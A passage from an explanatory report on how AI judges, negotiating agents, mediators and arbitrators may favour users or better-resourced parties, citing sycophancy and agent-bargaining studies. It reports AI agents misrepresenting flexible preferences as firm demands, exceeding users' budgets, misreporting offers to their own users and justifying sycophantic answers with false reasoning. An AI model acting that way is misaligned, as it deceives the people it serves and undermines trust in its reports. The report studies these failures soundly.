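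Klem and Peters could not see what the companies had added to their apps, so the cause is unknown. One possibility is that the companies instructed the apps to be warm and supportive. For DeepSeek, Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony might favor consistent judgments. But the same Chinese company runs both the app and the API, so culture alone wouldn't explain why the two differ.

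The apps were also more likely than the API to accept the user's framing in some cases. On posts where the forum had blamed the writer, ChatGPT-5.3 accepted the writer's framing 63% of the time through the API and 93% in the app. These figures are less reliable than the verdicts, because GPT-4o did the scoring. Where two human checkers agreed, GPT-4o judged that 52% of replies accepted the framing, while the humans judged that 30% did.

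A deposit scheme that builds its own adjudicator would probably use an API, while a tenant looking for advice would probably open an app. A good result from either the API or the app gives little assurance about the other.

Many apps also remember their users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and had models summarize them into memory profiles. The models then answered requests for personal advice with and without a profile. With a profile, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

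Memory could favor those Galanter called repeat players. A letting agent who uses the same chatbot every day would have a detailed profile, while a tenant with one dispute might have none. This is a guess from findings on general advice, since the study did not test disputes in which both parties had given their accounts.

### "I believe" and "they believe"

Models may also respond to the word "I" itself. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions with a wrong opinion about the answer. When the user simply wrote "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

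The researchers then attributed the opinion to a person with a stated level of expertise, either the user ("As an expert in abstract algebra, I...") or someone else ("An expert in abstract algebra... they believe"). All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. The level of expertise hardly mattered, as no model's agreement with a self-described beginner and with an expert differed by more than 4.4%.

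This appears to conflict with the small effect of third-person rewriting on the Reddit stories. But an exam question presents the opinion without a supporting story, so the model has little information besides who holds it, whereas a Reddit story keeps its slant when "I" becomes "she". The two tests also used different models, and all seven in the exam test were small.

A chatbot might therefore agree more readily when a tenant writes "I think this is fair wear and tear" than when the tenant writes "my friend thinks this is fair wear and tear". The difference would probably matter most if the tenant gave no reasons.

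### Is it favoritism or ordinary updating?

People often know things that a model doesn't, so a user's opinion can be useful information, and a model should sometimes change its answer in response. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) argues that much apparent sycophancy comes from doing this too readily. On this account, the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight, as it might with a claim from any source, rather than trying to please anyone.

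They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) with exam questions that the models had answered correctly. They then added a claim that supported a wrong answer, and varied who made it. Several results fit their explanation:

- Claims from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own opinion did.
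- The more accurate a source had supposedly been in the past, the more often the models followed it.
- When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often.
- The user's claim had about the same effect when the models were told that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer.

One contrary result is that the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on who makes the claim.

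The private-grader test is evidence against the idea that the model adjusts its answer to its audience, but not against the idea that training rewarded it for pleasing people. A model that learned in training to agree with users might keep agreeing even when no user will see its answer.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that an opinion from "a Stanford professor" generally influenced older models more than the user's own opinion. Together with the first-person results, this suggests that, roughly, a credible source has the most influence, then the user, then an ordinary third party. In a deposit dispute, a landlord who quotes a surveyor might therefore influence a chatbot more than the tenant who is using it. Whether that is fair depends on whether the surveyor's report exists and supports the landlord's point.

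Uncertainty accounts for another part of the effect. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same exam questions 50 or 100 times to see how consistent their answers were. They then suggested a wrong answer and counted how often each model switched to it. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 29.9% of the time when its earlier answers had varied and 13.9% of the time when they had all been the same. Uncertainty can't explain the switches that followed consistent answers.

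### Does updating explain side-taking in disputes?

The updating explanation is most plausible when the user's claim could be informative. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, the model had both accounts whichever party was the user, so the label "my side" added no facts about the dispute.

The label could still be evidence of who is right if people who consult chatbots about their disputes were usually in the right. By the same rule that applies to a strong brief, users would have to be in the right about 107 times as often as their opponents to justify GPT-4.1's average shift. The exact number means little, because the probabilities behind a forced one-word answer are a poor measure of belief, but any plausible ratio would be far lower.

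When GPT-4.1 was instructed not to be sycophantic, its verdicts turned against the user. This is also hard to explain as updating on evidence, because the instruction contained no evidence against the user.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by deference on factual questions and *social sycophancy*, which includes excessive support for a user's moral views, and found no consistent evidence of one. A dispute can involve both, since the carpet's age is a question of fact and whether the landlord is being unreasonable is closer to a moral judgment. Feng and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic on subjective questions, which suggests that the user's advantage would be greatest on issues such as fair wear and tear.

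The updating explanation matters most for remedies, because a model that is less swayed by its user may also be less responsive to evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a correct suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better on a sycophancy test alone, but as an adjudicator it might not revise its decision when the landlord produced a genuine invoice.

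Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off in two small open models. They set 1,000 of each model's billions of internal numbers to zero, choosing ones that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

Some remedies may avoid this. Like Christian and Mazor, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that plain instructions against sycophancy can backfire. A method that makes the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better, bringing sycophancy close to zero in six models without making them ignore genuine evidence. This method resembles the instruction that failed for Christian and Mazor, but here the model could reason before it answered.

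Feng and colleagues found that reasoning usually made models less sycophantic, but that when models did give in, they sometimes justified the answer with one-sided arguments or false calculations.

### Experiments that could tell the effects apart

In tests on newer models, Shapira and colleagues used exam questions, and Klem and Peters showed the models one account at a time. Neither repeated the side swap with both accounts present, so Christian and Mazor's result for GPT-4.1 may not hold for current models.

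An evaluator could fill the gap by preparing several versions of the same deposit file. The baseline would contain both accounts under neutral labels, followed by a neutral question. Each of the other versions would change one thing:

| Change to the baseline | What a change in the verdict would measure |
|---|---|
| Remove the landlord's account | The effect of hearing only one side |
| Ask a question that assumes the tenant is right | The effect of the user's framing |
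| Label the tenant's account "my side" | Favoring the user |
| Add a neutral clerk's unsupported opinion that the tenant is right | Updating on a claim from someone who is not the user |

The evaluator should also run the file with the landlord as the user, since a model could favor tenants whether or not they are the user. To compare sycophancy with updating, the evaluator would need a second version of the clerk's opinion in which the user gives it in the same words. Neither version should contain new evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) describes a filter that can check this by removing any prompt that gives the model a real reason to change its answer.

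A further test would deliberately add evidence, such as a dated photograph from the landlord that shows the carpet without stains. A model that weighs evidence properly should move towards the landlord by the same amount, in log-odds, whichever party is the user. If it moved less when the tenant was the user, it would be discounting evidence against its user, and a general readiness to update could not explain the difference.

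## Negotiations between stronger and weaker AI agents

Money can help a party even when no judge decides the dispute. Suppose the landlord and the tenant each have an AI agent negotiate over the £400. If the landlord has paid for a better agent, the landlord may keep more of the money, even without any of the biases described so far, such as a judge model's tendency to favor AI-written text.

Skill matters in bargaining because most deals could happen at many prices. If a seller could get $18,000 for a car elsewhere and the buyer could get the same car elsewhere for $22,000, any price in between leaves both better off. These two amounts are the parties' *fallbacks*, and the $4,000 between them is the *surplus*. The agents are bargaining over how to divide it:

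price = seller's fallback + s × (buyer's fallback − seller's fallback)

Here s is the seller's share of the surplus. An even split (s = 0.5) gives a price of $20,000. If a better agent raises the seller's share to 0.6, the price is $20,400. The buyer still gains from the deal, but $400 less. There is no rule for the right price, so experiments on sales can show who gained from a better agent but not whether the gain was deserved.

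### Nine models as buyers and sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, on 50 products with five budgets.

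The main measure is the discount that the buyer wins:

price reduction rate = (retail price − agreed price) / retail price

OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded little as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. But o3 closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it sold often and at good prices.

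The researchers also tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger versions got better prices in both roles.

The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's model did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

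The table applies the study's average discounts to an invented car with a retail price of $20,000 and a wholesale cost of $16,000. DeepSeek-R1 is the strong agent.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount | Price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $18,778 | $2,778 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $18,984 | $2,984 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $19,402 | $3,402 |
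| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.27% | $17,746 | $1,746 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $16,530 | $530 |

In this example, using GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1 costs the buyer $624 and the seller $2,248, about four-fifths of the seller's profit. Zhu and colleagues report that sellers using GPT-3.5 earned 14% less, but that figure compares the prices paid, not the profits.

Businesses therefore have a strong reason to buy a good selling agent. Once a business has one, a customer can recover only a modest amount by upgrading their own agent.

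These discounts come from 39 negotiations that every pairing in the comparison completed, so they exclude cases where an agent failed outright. Qwen 2.5 7B agreed to a price above its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Some buying agents revealed a large budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price above retail.

Having more money to spend didn't help. Average discounts varied by almost nine points across budgets, and agents with generous budgets tended to settle early. Part of this difference is automatic, since an agent with a low budget can complete a purchase only if it gets a large discount.

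### A market with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal strength trading for real people. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were to be honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

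Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know this.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

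People in the real market took part in a little over five deals each on average. At these rates, a weaker agent would have cost a participant about $14. Nobody lost this money, because the real market used only Opus agents. Anthropic also warns that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

The employees mostly did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four markets without saying which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have detected only a strong preference. Customers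 outside an experiment would find the disadvantage even harder to notice, since they would never see what another agent could have got them.

### The same bargain with different instructions

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) is sometimes cited alongside these two studies, but it shows something different. Each participant wrote instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota and for an agent selling one, with the same fallbacks of $18,000 and $22,000 as in the example above. Participants could first test their instructions in simulated negotiations. They earned a bonus of one thousandth of the average surplus their agents won, up to a maximum of $4.

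Everyone had the same goal, but the outcomes varied widely. The wording of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and measured traits of the people who wrote them explained about 17%. Using better models made little difference, so the gaps came mainly from the people instructing the agents. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well *machine fluency* and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

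This gives articulate people another advantage, though not necessarily the same people who do well face to face. Bronevetsky (2026), summarizing a talk by Imas, notes that the gender gap in negotiations between agents was the reverse of the gap between people.

By contrast, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books, and the researchers re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

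The difference may come from who wrote the instructions. Imas and colleagues had participants write a full strategy. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed people and their answers shaped the agents' instructions, which may have removed much of the benefit of writing well. If so, having agents interview their users would be a simple way to help people who don't know how to instruct them.

Good instructions are also easy to copy. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents with instructions from competition entrants. Warmer agents consistently did better, and anyone can tell an agent to be friendly at no cost.

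### Are the gaps between models closing?

The largest gaps in Zhu and colleagues' experiment involve GPT-3.5, an earlier-generation model. Replacing it with Qwen 2.5 14B cut the buyer's loss on the invented car from $624 to $206.

Newer models do not bargain equally well, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, gave 13 models the same 1,800 negotiations against a simulated opponent with fixed rules, so any difference came from the model being tested. They split performance into two parts:

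surplus won = share of possible deals closed × average share of the surplus in those deals

The leading models closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how much of the surplus they won. In a hypothetical example, two agents each close 98% of possible deals, with one winning 60% of the surplus and the other 45%. Their overall scores are 0.59 and 0.44, yet both users would see an agent that nearly always gets a deal.

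The leading models in this test were about equally good at reaching agreement, but some got better prices than others. The test compares models at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the differences in surplus are shrinking.

### When the user stays involved

A party with time to supervise its agent may also have an advantage. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026), Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. Both agents in a negotiation used the same model. In some negotiations, one agent could also consult a user simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra, while the other had only written instructions.

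The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The advantage was largest when the parties were only dividing money or agreeing on a price. It disappeared when the user answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", so the gain seems to have come from what the user contributed. A real person might contribute less than GPT-5.6 Terra, which is a capable negotiator.

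Agents with a user also misrepresented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% without a user. In one case, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

Hardening a preference into a firm demand gained the agents little, as its correlation with the payout was only 0.08. Agents may harden their demands when a negotiation is already going badly, which could hide some benefit, but the result is no reason to recommend the tactic. If a tenant would like £300 back but would accept £250, an agent that calls £300 final could lose a good settlement.

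Some agents also misled their own users. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in half of its negotiations, for example by misreporting an offer, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. This behavior was unrelated to how much the agent won, so it can't be detected from the payout.

### Deeper inequality or cheaper help?

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue that agents could deepen existing divides, though they also see ways agents could reduce them. The paper separates three kinds of advantage: having an agent at all, having a better one, and having more of them. A large landlord could have all three. It could also refine its agent's instructions over thousands of negotiations, like the repeat players who fight many similar cases in court.

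Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect AI agents to give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. An agent could challenge an unfair charge that its user would otherwise have paid. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* makes a similar point about leases, which become worth negotiating when an agent does the work.

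An agent can also help by searching, even if it bargains badly. Suppose sellers quote prices spread evenly between $18,000 and $20,000 for the same car. The average lowest price among n quotes is:

$18,000 + $2,000 / (n + 1)

One quote averages $19,000 and the best of four averages $18,400, so asking three more sellers saves $600 on average. That is almost as much as the buyer in the earlier example saved by switching from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. Getting more quotes doesn't help the tenant in a deposit dispute, who can deal with only one landlord.

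Both views could be right. A tenant who would have accepted the landlord's first offer may gain from a cheap agent and still get a worse deal than a tenant with a better one. But if the landlord starts using a strong agent at the same time, the tenant could end up worse off than if neither side had an agent.

The experiments on unequal models compare a weak agent with a strong one, so they don't show whether a weak agent is better than none. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 216 people in bargaining games, and the two groups won similar amounts overall. That suggests the models could help people who bargain worse than average or have no time to bargain. But custom-built statistical agents won more than either group, so a party that can afford specialized software might keep an advantage over parties using a general chatbot.

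### A guaranteed agent for everyone

A government or a marketplace could guarantee everyone a competent agent. This would help most where people now have very weak agents or none. In the worked example, moving from GPT-3.5 to a mid-sized model recovered two-thirds of the buyer's loss. A richer party could still buy a better agent, so the remaining gap would depend on how much better the best agents are than the guaranteed one.

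Most employees in Anthropic's experiment didn't notice that they had a weaker agent, so relying on people to ask for an upgrade would be unwise. The guaranteed agent should be the default. Its provider should test the prices it gets, but also whether it stays within its user's budget and reports offers accurately, because failures there could do more harm than slightly smaller discounts.

The agent would also need to learn what its user wants. In *Project Swap*, an agent's ranking of books after a five-minute chat matched its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents didn't know enough about what their users wanted, not because they traded badly.

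A guarantee would achieve little if websites refused to deal with the agent. Pattison and colleagues point out that platforms can block users' agents through technical barriers and terms of service. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an authorized agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms.

### Matching agents of similar ability

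A marketplace could instead pair agents of similar ability or run both sides on the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. Using the same model is simpler, because negotiating ability is hard to reduce to one score. Of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, o3 would rank first by price, but GPT-4.1 would rank first by total profit as a seller.

Pairing agents by ability also requires a choice of partners, which a tenant doesn't have. In an open market, it could leave people with weak agents trading mainly with each other. They would avoid the strongest opponents but lose access to those opponents' goods, and their agents would still make mistakes such as exceeding a budget.

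Giving both parties the same model would not make them equal either. Imas and colleagues found large differences that came from people's instructions, and a landlord could use a better model outside the marketplace to write instructions for the standard agent inside it. Having the agent ask both parties the same questions might reduce this advantage, but the landlord would still know more about the rules and have better records.

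Another approach is to leave less room for haggling. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among agents. For example, if the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is usually to bid what the item is worth to the bidder, so a cleverer bargaining agent gains little. A richer bidder can still outbid a poorer one. Auctions also need several bidders, so they can't settle a dispute between two people.

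In a deposit dispute, the tenant's best protection may be the right to refuse a settlement and go to an adjudicator. Suppose both parties expect the adjudicator to return £200 to the tenant, and each would give up £30 to avoid the trouble. The tenant would accept £170 or more, and the landlord would pay up to £230. A weak agent can cost the tenant at most £30 compared with the expected award, as long as it rejects offers below £170. If the tenant found the process daunting enough to give up £150 to avoid it, they would accept as little as £50, and the landlord's better agent could win a settlement up to £150 below the expected award.

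## AI mediators and arbitrators working with real people

The landlord and the tenant could take the dispute to a neutral third party instead of bargaining through agents. A *mediator* helps the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. An *arbitrator* hears both sides and makes a binding decision, called an *award*.

Presentation can affect either task at several points. Both usually start from a summary of the dispute, and if an AI summary omits a point that the tenant explained badly, the rest of the process relies mostly on the landlord's account. The summary's wording also frames the dispute, since "damage to the carpet" and "wear to the carpet" suggest different answers. Only the arbitrator writes an award, but a mediator may propose a settlement, and if it proposes £150 for the tenant, the parties then argue about that figure.

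A party can refuse a mediator's proposal, so a biased mediator can do less direct harm than a biased arbitrator. But the bias may be harder to detect, because a mediator doesn't have to give reasons.

### Group statements and minority opinions

The best-known experiments on AI mediation concern political questions, not disputes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticize it, and the system writes a revised version.

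The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

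A system that looks for common ground could just repeat the majority's view. To check for this, the researchers converted the opinions and statements into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how close they were. Successful statements included dissenting opinions without overriding the majority's position.

This result is encouraging, but it only shows which opinions the statements reflect, and people in either the majority or the minority may write well or badly. The voting step should help weak writers because it gives every member equal weight. But the system has to predict each person's vote from what they wrote, and a short or confused opinion gives it less information. Rewriting one member's opinion in halting English and rerunning the process would show whether the statement then reflected that member's view less.

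The system also does not check facts, which matters more when a landlord confidently gives the wrong age for a carpet than when people discuss their values.

### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch's experiment is closer to a real dispute. A buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one has arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other, and they can negotiate over the refund, the two reviews and apologies.

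The 164 sellers were people recruited online in the United States, but GPT-4o always played the buyer. The experiment therefore tested how an AI mediator affects one person in a dispute with a machine, not how it treats two people. In the AI-mediated disputes, GPT-5 mini decided after each message whether to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the mediator's messages. The 50 human mediators were also recruited online and had no professional experience as mediators.

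| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The gap between AI and human mediators is 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

The clearest result was that sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator's messages, while human mediators made no significant difference. GPT-4.1 scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

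### Who gained from the mediation?

To measure the value of a settlement, Hale and Gratch had each seller divide 100 points among the four issues beforehand. The buyer's points were fixed. A party's score was:

score = sum over the issues of (points for the issue × share of it that the party won)

If either side walked away, both scored zero.

When the parties cared about different things, sellers scored higher with an AI mediator than with a human one (p = .04). Buyers also scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .16), and the increase in the two parties' combined score was borderline (p = .056). A failed negotiation counts as zero, so the higher scores could reflect more agreements, better agreements or both.

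The estimated benefit was slightly larger for the seller than for the buyer, but the researchers did not test that difference, and their graphs for the two sides look similar. The experiment therefore does not show that the AI mediator favored either side.

A higher combined score would not show that a settlement was fair, either. The table scores two possible settlements using the buyer's points and the sellers' average points:

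| Settlement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed, no apologies | 73 | 30 | 103 |
| Full refund, buyer removes review and apologizes, seller's review stays | 57 | 61 | 118 |

The second settlement has the higher total but gives the buyer 16 fewer points. A mediator that aimed only for the highest total would recommend it, even if the seller had posted a false review.

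Hale and Gratch did not compare sellers by writing skill, language or education. They also let the mediators see how many points each party had given to each issue, which a real mediator has to work out from what the parties say. This removed a step where writing skill could matter a lot. If the tenant needs a good reference from the landlord more than the £400 but never manages to explain this, even a perfectly neutral mediator will not propose trading the money for the reference.

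The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The human mediators often made vague suggestions, such as telling both sides they would have to compromise. The AI proposed specific deals, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping. Specific proposals are more useful, but they give a mediator more opportunity to favor one side.

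An experiment could test whether an AI mediator favors the more articulate party by polishing one party's messages only for the mediator, while the other party still saw the originals. If the mediator's proposals became more generous to the party whose messages were polished, the wording would be the cause.

### When one party refuses to give way

Parties also differ in assertiveness. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from China. A language model played every role, and the researchers told some parties to follow a particular strategy. A mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final proposal.

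With no assigned strategies, 82% of mediations succeeded. The success rate fell to 29% when one randomly chosen party competed, pursuing its own interests with little regard for the other side's, and to 11% when all parties competed.

The simulation did not measure who got the better terms, so it cannot show whether the mediator rewarded assertive parties. It does suggest that an assertive party can often prevent a settlement, which hurts the party that needs a settlement more, such as a tenant who dreads adjudication.

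Agreement is also a poor sign that a weaker party did well. When all parties were told to put the others' interests first, 97% of mediations succeeded, but satisfaction was lower than when all parties sought a compromise (53 against 59 on a 100-point scale). These scores describe simulated people, so they can't show how satisfied real parties would be, but they are a reason to ask them.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

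Arbitration is further along than mediation in putting AI into a formal process. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how its system for construction disputes works:

1. Each party submits a statement, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the party corrects the summary.
2. The AI writes an account of the whole case, including each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. Both parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
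3. The AI analyzes the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews the analysis and gives feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

The parties see the output of the first two steps but not the analysis or the draft award. So they can correct the AI's account of what they said, but not how it weighed their arguments. If the model treated confident wording as a sign of a stronger claim, as the models that reviewed conference papers seemed to do, it would probably do so in the part the parties cannot see.

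Restricting cases to documents removes any effect of accent or nerves, but it means parties can only make their case in writing. A builder who explains things well in person but badly on paper would be worse off.

The AAA-ICDR says it trained the system on its own past construction awards, so the system could have learned any preference for well-presented claims that the arbitrators who wrote those awards had.

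The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and delivers decisions 20% to 25% sooner. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated three weeks before the system's launch in November 2025, gives the same range for speed as a result of early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45, but none of these figures measures who wins. As of March 2026, the system had not yet produced its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

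The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI to show a legal team how an arbitrator might analyze its case. The team can then fix weak points before filing. This could help an inexperienced party more than an experienced one, but only if the inexperienced party knows about the tool, can afford it and understands the results.

### A Canadian award set aside

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator appeared to have left part of the decision to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). A care provider had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute.

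The award supported its reasoning with an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration, none of which existed as cited. Its other citations appeared only in its summaries of the parties' positions, so the arbitrator's own legal reasoning relied entirely on invented sources. The court concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and failed to check the result. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's own judgment.

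The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. It had no power to review the merits and did not find that the claim had been wrongly dismissed. It pointed out that an appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement in another contract. The new arbitrator could reach the same result by citing real authorities.

The court accepted that decision-makers can use assistants and said that minimal use of AI, or use on a minor issue, might not invalidate an award. The award's validity depended on how far the problem undermined the process and affected the outcome.

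Invented citations are unusually easy to prove because anyone can look up the case number and find a different case. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how a party could detect too much reliance on AI without such obvious errors. A model that preferred one side's prose would leave no comparable evidence, because it could cite real cases and still give too much weight to the better-written argument.

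Both sides in the Quebec case had lawyers, who could check the citations and bring a challenge within the three months allowed. A person without a lawyer might never discover the same defect.

### AI assistants for the Crown Court

In June 2026, the British government announced plans for AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. Reports differ on who will use them. Scottish Legal News' *England* says judges will get assistants to help prepare cases. Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court* quotes the Ministry of Justice as saying they will help legal professionals with research and case analysis, and mentions a separate AI tool for judges. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* lists judges, lawyers and court staff as users, and says developers have yet to build the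 technology.

The ministry plans to test the assistants in controlled settings before anyone uses them in the Crown Court. The pilot has no results yet, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants a thorough evaluation of it.

Suttle's point that research tools can shape a judge's decision applies to summaries too. Suppose the prosecution submits a well-organized file and the defense a few disordered pages. A tool that summarizes both could cut more from the defense's case because its main points are harder to find. Measuring only the hours saved would miss this problem. An evaluation could also have experts mark the important points in each side's file beforehand, then count how many appear in the summary.

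Courts elsewhere are more cautious. In September 2026, Quebec's courts issued guidelines that restrict judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*.

### Do the safeguards protect the weaker party?

Giving both parties the same chance to correct an AI's summaries doesn't guarantee them equal protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI leaves an important point out of 10% of summaries, whoever wrote the original. If a landlord's agent notices nine in ten of these omissions, 1% of the agent's summaries remain incomplete. If tenants who read English slowly notice four in ten, 6% of their summaries remain incomplete, which is six times the agent's rate.

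The provider could reduce this gap by showing the original and the summary side by side, in the party's own language, and asking a separate question about each point, such as "You wrote that the stain was there in March. Is that in the summary?" Answering such a question is easier than reviewing several pages. A general invitation to comment, as in the second step of the American process, could give the better writer another chance to argue.

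Human review works best if the reviewer reads the original submissions. An arbitrator who reads only the AI's analysis cannot notice an argument that the analysis left out. An arbitrator who has the originals but starts from a persuasive draft may still look mainly for mistakes in it instead of considering the opposite result. To counter this, the arbitrator could record a provisional view before opening the draft. The provider could also publish how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome and which party benefits from the changes.

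Appeals offer little protection in arbitration. The Quebec Superior Court explained that an award is final and that a court can annul it only on listed grounds, such as a serious breach of the agreed procedure, and not because it is wrong or unreasonable. American law is similarly narrow. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award in the United States. In an early American case, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction. A party who lost because of poor writing would have even less evidence to bring to a court.

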